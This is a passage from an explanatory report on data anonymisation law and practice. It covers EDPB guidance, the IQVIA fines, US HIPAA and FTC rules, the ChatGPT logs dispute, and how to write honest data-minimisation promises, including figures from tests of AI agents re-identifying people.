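The attacker also has to be able to tell which guesses are right. The board does not count an attack as effective if it infers the salaries of a big organisation's staff but succeeds for only one employee, and the attacker cannot tell which one. In the example in section one, the attacker who names only the clear matches probably meets this standard, while the one who names every shopper probably does not. The draft sets no minimum precision, so an assessor should report the precision of the confident answers separately.

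### Cheaper attacks, and data that becomes personal again

The exception for disproportionate effort is the legal counterpart of practical obscurity. The board writes in paragraph 92 that time and cost would not generally stop anyone from running the known techniques, and that AI agents will probably reduce both further. It adds in paragraph 93 that effort matters most when the outside data is scattered or hard to find, and that AI may reduce this effort too where the sources are public.

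These paragraphs contain no measurements, but the low cost of the agents that Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested supports them. The effort exception is therefore a weak defence for a transcript whose details appear on public web pages. It remains strong where the information needed to identify the person is private, since an agent cannot search a till log that the chain does not share.

Under paragraph 35, data becomes personal again if better technology or new outside data makes identification more than insignificantly likely, and the controller is accountable for whatever it does with the data from then on. A university that downloaded anonymous traces in 2026 could come under the GDPR in 2028 without having done anything new. The board sets no interval for the reassessments it recommends.

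### One blurred video, three holders

The chain's four weeks of face-blurred footage show how much the holder matters.

| Holder | Whose means count | What could connect the footage to a person | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | the shop's | till log, staff who know customers, unblurred originals if it keeps them | personal |
| A consultancy working for the shop | the shop's | the same | personal |
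| An independent university | the university's | photos on social media, a researcher who recognises a neighbour | probably personal, arguable for a short extract |
| The public | those of anyone who might watch | all of the above | personal |

The shop's case is simple, because deleting the unblurred originals would not remove the till log.

Whether data are personal for a research partner depends first on whom the partner works for. The board gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency acts on the retailer's behalf, so the records are personal data for both, even if the agency could not identify anybody by itself. The same applies to the consultancy that studies the aisles for the chain. The board contrasts this with a hospital that gives patient records without direct identifiers to an independent institute, which sets its own purposes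 and will never return the data. In that case, whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying patients.

The objection that nobody can treat a shopper differently weeks after her visit is strongest for an independent university, which has no till log and no contact with the shop. The objection may succeed for one day of video stored on locked computers. It is much weaker for four weeks of video, because one dated photo on social media could link a name to all of a shopper's visits that month. With hundreds of shoppers a day, the university would find it hard to show that this risk is insignificant for all of them.

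If the university is reasonably likely to pass the footage to someone who may be able to identify a person in it, the footage becomes personal data for the university too. This could happen if a journal requires authors to publish their data.

If the chain published the footage, it could not claim the footage was anonymous by showing that most viewers recognise nobody, because neighbours, former partners and journalists could watch it too. In *OC v Commission*, the Court of Justice considered whether investigative journalists could identify the person described in a press release, since the release was meant for the press.

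Even if the footage were anonymous for the university, the chain would still need a legal basis for the anonymisation itself and would have to inform customers of who receives the result.

### Italy's fine for IQVIA

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the same ideas to a real database in decision no. 710 of 23 September 2026, fining IQVIA Solutions Italy 7 million euros. The company, part of a multinational group that analyses health data, had built a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors and maintained that the data was anonymous.

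*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IQVIA commissioned an add-on to the software in which the doctors kept their records. The add-on extracted the records and sent them to IQVIA, and the doctors got their software subscription free. IQVIA used the resulting database for studies that drug companies requested, and gave those companies only aggregated reports.

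The Garante rejected the claim of anonymity because each patient had a fixed code that made it possible to follow them over time. According to the EDPB's official English summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the code came with birth year, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. Together these made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, with health data for about 3,080 of them. Under the draft guidelines, even this share, one patient in 300, would make the whole database personal data unless IQVIA handled those records separately.

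The summary reports no measured rate of re-identification, and the Garante evidently did not need one, because the structure of the records was enough. The Garante also found that IQVIA had no proper legal basis, had not adequately informed patients, and had not assessed the risks to them. imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) adds that the company had set no retention period and that some data went back to 2001.

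The Garante treated IQVIA as the controller from the moment the data left the doctors. A company that designs the collection cannot claim that it only received someone else's anonymous data. If the consultancy supplied the supermarket's cameras and blurring software and chose what to study, it could be a controller of the original images of faces too.

IQVIA has 120 days to comply if it wants to keep using the data. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the records themselves, with safeguards the Garante specifies. The company reserves the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

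The French regulator, CNIL, fined another IQVIA subsidiary 5 million euros in May 2026 (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, CNIL did not accept the subsidiary's data as anonymous because each patient had a unique code, the records were detailed enough to reconstruct a patient's care, and IQVIA could combine them with public data, notably from social media.

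### Relative or absolute?

Under the absolute view, data is personal for everybody if anyone could identify the person, while under the relative view it depends on whether each holder has the means to do so. Regulators long treated pseudonymised data as always personal, according to an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reposted on the blog centennial-man (2025). The judgment in *EDPS v SRB* departed from that position. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, interprets the judgment as explicitly confirming the relative view.

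The best argument for the absolute view is that data can pass from a holder who cannot identify the people in it to one who can. A holder who considers its copy anonymous has no duty under the GDPR to secure it, delete it or tell anyone about a leak, although a thief may be able to identify everyone in it. Nobody can list every possible holder and everything each of them knows. The board concedes this difficulty when it warns that the contextual approach can wrongly treat data as anonymous because the assessor did not know that somebody had the means to identify people in it.

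Supporters of the relative view reply that some intelligence agency could identify almost anyone, so under the absolute view hardly any detailed data would be anonymous. Organisations would then have little reason to remove identifying details. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, from the newsletter digidata (2026), argues that if contextual anonymisation becomes too unattractive, controllers will keep processing personal data in more opaque ways. A holder who cannot tell whose record is whose also cannot do much for the people in the data, such as sending them a copy of their records.

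The Court has settled on the relative view in principle, and the rules on contractors and onward transfers close some of the gaps that worry its critics. The choice of view matters most when a secret key is the only link to a name, as with short coded comments. It matters much less for video and location traces, because too many people have outside information that could identify someone, such as what coat they wore or where they live.

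### The Commission's proposed definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative view into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

The second sentence goes further than the board's draft and would weaken the argument that the university's footage becomes personal data once the university is likely to pass it on. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS jointly urged lawmakers not to adopt the change.

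The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) reported that negotiations on the GDPR part of the package were still under way in July 2026. It wrote that the talks "focus (or have focused)" on the concept of personal data, which suggests that the redefinition may already have been dropped. Unless lawmakers adopt the redefinition, the current definition and the Court's judgment apply. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata, which supports a simpler rule, welcomes the contextual approach of the board's draft but considers it too burdensome in practice.

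### The American rules

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. Its best-known anonymity rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. These organisations can make data "de-identified" in two ways.

Under the safe harbour route, organisations must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs and biometric identifiers. They must reduce dates to years and ZIP codes to the first three digits, and delete those digits too if 20,000 people or fewer live in the area they cover. They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. This rule would have blocked the release that exposed Governor Weld, which contained full birth dates and ZIP codes.

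Under the expert determination route, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is "very small", and must document the analysis. This route is closer to the European test, since it depends on who receives the data and what other information is reasonably available.

The safe harbour is easy to apply, but it does not adapt to AI. If the hospital's laboratory worker were a patient and told a doctor about her choir and the beehives, neither detail would be on the list of identifiers to remove. Under guidance that the US health department issued in 2012, merely knowing about studies of re-identification does not amount to actual knowledge about a particular dataset. A published attack by an agent therefore would not end the protection, whereas in Europe it could make the data personal again. The rule also discourages organisations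 from testing their own data, because one that finds a patient then has actual knowledge and is in a worse legal position than if it had not tested.

HIPAA would not cover the supermarket's footage of its aisles. In the US, the chain would answer mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers. In 2012 the FTC said it would not consider data reasonably linkable to a person if the company takes reasonable steps to de-identify it, publicly commits not to re-identify it, and binds recipients by contract to the same promise. California's privacy law has much the same conditions. Both sets of conditions give contracts a central role, while the EDPB accepts contracts only as support for technical measures.

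The two systems agree more closely on codes. FTC staff wrote in 2024 that hashing, which turns an email address or phone number into a fixed string of characters, does not make data anonymous, because companies can still use that string to track a person. That year, the security company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million over FTC charges that it had promised to share users' browsing data only in aggregated and anonymous form, while a subsidiary sold detailed browsing records with a unique identifier for each browser.

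## Writing a data-minimisation promise that holds

The supermarket chain should drop the word "anonymised" from the sign at its door, because regulators consider it misleading while shoppers remain identifiable. The sign can promise data minimisation instead, meaning that the chain collects and keeps no more data than it needs. The chain can honour that promise whatever attackers learn to do, because it describes the chain's own conduct. Many phrases that sound like data minimisation promise much less.

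### Five common promises

When a shop's sign reads "We blur faces", the blurring protects a shopper from face recognition and from anyone who knows only her face, provided the shop does not keep the originals. Her coat, walk, companions and time of visit stay visible, and software can use them to recognise her. A more exact sign would be: "The camera blurs faces before it stores any video. Software could still recognise you by your clothes. We delete the video after two days."

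The word "only" is misleading in the promise "We store only skeletons or numerical vectors", because the shop has kept the part that identifies people. The promise does mean that nobody can watch the footage and spot a neighbour. But Duan and colleagues' tests showed that posture alone can identify people, and vectors may be riskier still, because they are meant to tell people apart.

"We keep only approximate location" can describe very different practices. An app that records a customer's district every half hour under one code collects 1,440 points in 30 days, while one that records it once a day and changes the code every night never has more than one point per code. The risk of re-identification falls only slowly as the areas get larger, so the promise should state the size of the areas, how often the app records a location and how long each code lasts.

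"We process on the device and delete" can be the strongest of the five, but it depends on what leaves the device. A camera that sends out a head count and one that sends out vectors both process images on the device. "Delete" also needs a deadline and a list of exceptions. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) promises to erase a deleted chat permanently within 30 days, unless OpenAI has to keep it by law or for security. The exception already applied when OpenAI published this, because a US court had ordered it to keep deleted chats. The order stopped covering new chats on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to store some data from April to September.

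The usual promise about text is "We remove names from conversations." OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a procedure to "remove or 'scrub'" identifying information. Several researchers have matched Anthropic's interview transcripts to people. According to Li, the company says it may include "anonymized responses" from its next round of interviews in published findings. Neither company's wording covers what a person says about their job, illness or family.

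### Collecting less, and stripping what was collected

Companies use "minimisation" to mean either never recording a detail or recording it and removing it later. Only the first still protects people when models improve, because no future software can recover a detail that nobody recorded. A promise to remove details later holds only as long as attackers can't use what is left to identify people.

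A court order made OpenAI keep ordinary users' deleted chats, overriding its promise to erase them within 30 days. Some business customers had an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI wrote that the order didn't affect their data "because it is not stored."

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, drew the same conclusion in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. He said that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with", and added that minimisation also means not keeping data longer than necessary. Deleting data promptly gives much of the same protection as never collecting it, provided the deletion happens before someone steals or copies the data, a court obtains it, or someone analyses it with a better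 model.

Collecting less data limits a company's ability to answer questions it thinks of later, and a chatbot can't remember last month's conversation without storing something about it. Collecting less also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because just two details, a person's home and workplace, often match nobody else. The risk of re-identification depends on how much the data reveals about each person, not on its size.

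### Counting visitors in three ways

Suppose a store wants to know how many people come in. It is open 12 hours a day and has about 1,000 visitors a day, or 28,000 visits in four weeks. It could store blurred video, one vector per visit, or only an hourly count made by the camera.

| | Blurred video | Vectors | Hourly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held after four weeks | 336 hours per camera | 28,000 lists of 4,096 numbers | 336 numbers |
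| What a thief or a court could get | clothes, walks, companions, times | a means of recognising the same people in other footage | how busy the shop was |
| Effect of better software | reveals new clues in old footage | smaller, because the network discarded the rest of the picture | none |
| What the shop cannot find out later | very little | anything the vectors leave out, such as what people bought | how many visitors came back |

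Vectors have one advantage over video. An attacker in 2030 could run new software on old video and find clues that today's programs miss, but could not do this if the shop had kept only vectors. However, an attacker who has the same network and a clip of a shopper does not need better software to look for that shopper among the vectors. The vectors are also easy to steal, since all 28,000 would fit in less than half a gigabyte.

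The store might want to count each person only once a day. The camera can hold vectors in memory until closing time, count the different visitors and erase the vectors. The sign should then mention this, because the store can recognise people during the day.

Even hourly counts can reveal something. If the count is 1, somebody who knows that a neighbour was there learns that she was the only visitor. Adding differentially private noise with ε = 1 would hide any single visit and would usually change each count by 3 or less, under 4% of the average hourly count of 83. An employee can check that the camera counts correctly by counting visitors at the door for an hour.

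The store still films people for a moment, so it needs a legal basis and a sign. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, immediately anonymising data and deleting the originals counts in a company's favour if it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The sign can be short: "A camera counts the people who come in. It stores one number an hour and no pictures."

### The ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors also sued. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, the publishers asked for users' conversations. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then agreed to 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million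 after de-identifying them.

OpenAI told users that month that "your private conversations are yours". It said its procedure would remove personal identifying and other sensitive information, such as passwords. The *Times*'s outside lawyers and their consultants would be able to read the chats, and OpenAI would push for them to do so only in a secure environment.

Four weeks later OpenAI (2025) described the same procedure to the court much less favourably, saying it was "not designed to scrub information that is private but not directly identifying", such as medical details, source code or trading strategies. It added that researchers and journalists had traced de-identified data back to people before, citing the AOL searches. OpenAI was trying to avoid handing over the logs, so it had a motive to stress the weaknesses. But its description fits the test results on deleting names in earlier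 sections, and users would have benefited from reading it too.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he accepted three safeguards together: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material. The article doesn't estimate how many users could be identified. If even one conversation in 10,000 identified its user, that would be 2,000 conversations.

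The publishers then complained that OpenAI had removed too much. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that on 15 January Judge Wang told the company to redo the redactions quickly and remove less. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging among other things that its redactions had made the logs "unusable". Both complaints about the redaction could be right, because software can mask thousands of harmless words and still leave the sentence that identifies someone.

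The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable. The court will decide whether that was misconduct. Nobody can now hand over what users wrote in the deleted conversations.

OpenAI has since complied with the order. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes the de-identification as "intended to remove or mask" personal and other private information, and says access controls limit copying and printing. "Intended to" is more honest wording than "removes", but OpenAI gives no measured error rate in these posts or in its December filing.

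People outside the courts can also read chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Two users then filed a proposed class action, claiming that OpenAI had misled them about how private their chats are (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

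In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued in August that the plaintiff had agreed to its terms and privacy policy, which say it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). That argument may succeed in court, but a user can't tell from the phrase "third parties" that a contractor might read a whole conversation about her divorce. A useful promise names the kinds of people who will read the data and appears where users will see it.

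### Has anonymisation failed?

OpenAI's filing cites *Broken Promises of Privacy*, in which the law professor Paul Ohm argued in 2010 that anonymisation had failed. Ohm used the AOL, Weld and Netflix cases to show that almost any detail can identify somebody when combined with outside data. The supply of outside data keeps growing, and each successful match gives an attacker new facts to use in the next one. Ohm concluded that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous, but never both. He wanted lawmakers to stop treating data as safe merely because it no longer contained certain identifiers.

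Defenders of anonymisation reply that most demonstrated attacks targeted badly protected data or identified few people. El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 attacks in 2011 and found that only two had targeted data de-identified to existing standards. The one on health records re-identified about two in 15,000 of them (0.013%). Defenders also point out that medical and social research depends on shared data, and that giving up on anonymisation would harm it.

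Recent evidence weakens the first reply, at least for text. Masking software removes far more than AOL did, but in 2026 AI agents still named about half or more of the 53 easily identified interviewees whose transcripts Presidio had masked. So a widely used tool gives weak protection to the people who need it most. The rise in AgentDoxx scores over 15 months suggests that attacks also improve after data is released.

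Other evidence supports the defenders. Rewriting the same transcripts against a simulated attacker protected most of those people, and an agent named only 3.4% of all 1,250 interviewees. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls "anonymized data" a "gibberish term" and says that significant portions of almost any large dataset can easily be connected back to people. The interview figures do not support a claim that broad.

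Ohm has the better case on publishing detailed records about individuals. Publishers cannot take the records back when a stronger attack appears, and AI has made stronger attacks frequent. His claim about usefulness is less convincing. Hourly visitor counts with a little noise added are useful to a shop, and though they are not perfectly anonymous, the remaining risk is tiny. The best examples from defenders of anonymisation depend on careful rewriting, testing and limited access, but few promises to customers mention any of these.

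### A model promise

The chain can replace the video with counts, but researchers need its customer interviews in full sentences. Its promise therefore has to cover data that still carries some risk of re-identification.

The chain should say in its promise who might identify people. The EDPB's draft lists rogue employees, partners, friends, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals, and notes that a company may also have to transfer data under outside pressure. The chain does not need to print the whole list, but it should name anyone who could realistically get the transcripts. It should also say what kind of attack the assessor tried, how many people the attack identified correctly and incorrectly, and which attacks the assessor did not try.

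The board also wants organisations to keep records of their anonymisation, including the tests, after they have finished. With these records, the chain can repeat the test on the same volunteers, so that any rise in the result comes from better software or new outside data rather than different people. The chain should also retest after a leak. It should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results, and share the transcripts only in a way that lets it withdraw them.

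The numbers in this example are invented:

> We interviewed 100 customers about how they shop. We have deleted the recordings, removed names and addresses from the transcripts, and rewritten other details that could point to you, such as your job or your choir. The transcripts are not anonymous. Somebody who knows you might recognise you, and so might software that searches the web. Eight university researchers can read the transcripts on our computers but cannot download them. Two of our employees hold a list that links each transcript to a customer, so that we can delete yours if you ask. A court could order us to hand over the transcripts and the list. In November 2026 an outside assessor tested transcripts from 120 volunteers, edited in the same way. Three AI agents with web search tried to name each volunteer, with a budget of $20 per person. They named two people correctly and gave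 wrong names for three others. The true share they could name may be as high as 6 in 100. Both people they found were among the 20 volunteers with a public work profile, so your risk is higher if you have one. We did not test whether someone who has your emails could recognise your writing. We will repeat the test by 31 May 2027, and sooner if the transcripts leak or a much stronger AI model appears. If the agents then name four or more of the 120 volunteers, we will close access the same day and tell you within a week. We will then rewrite the transcripts and test them again, or delete them. We will delete everything by 31 December 2027.
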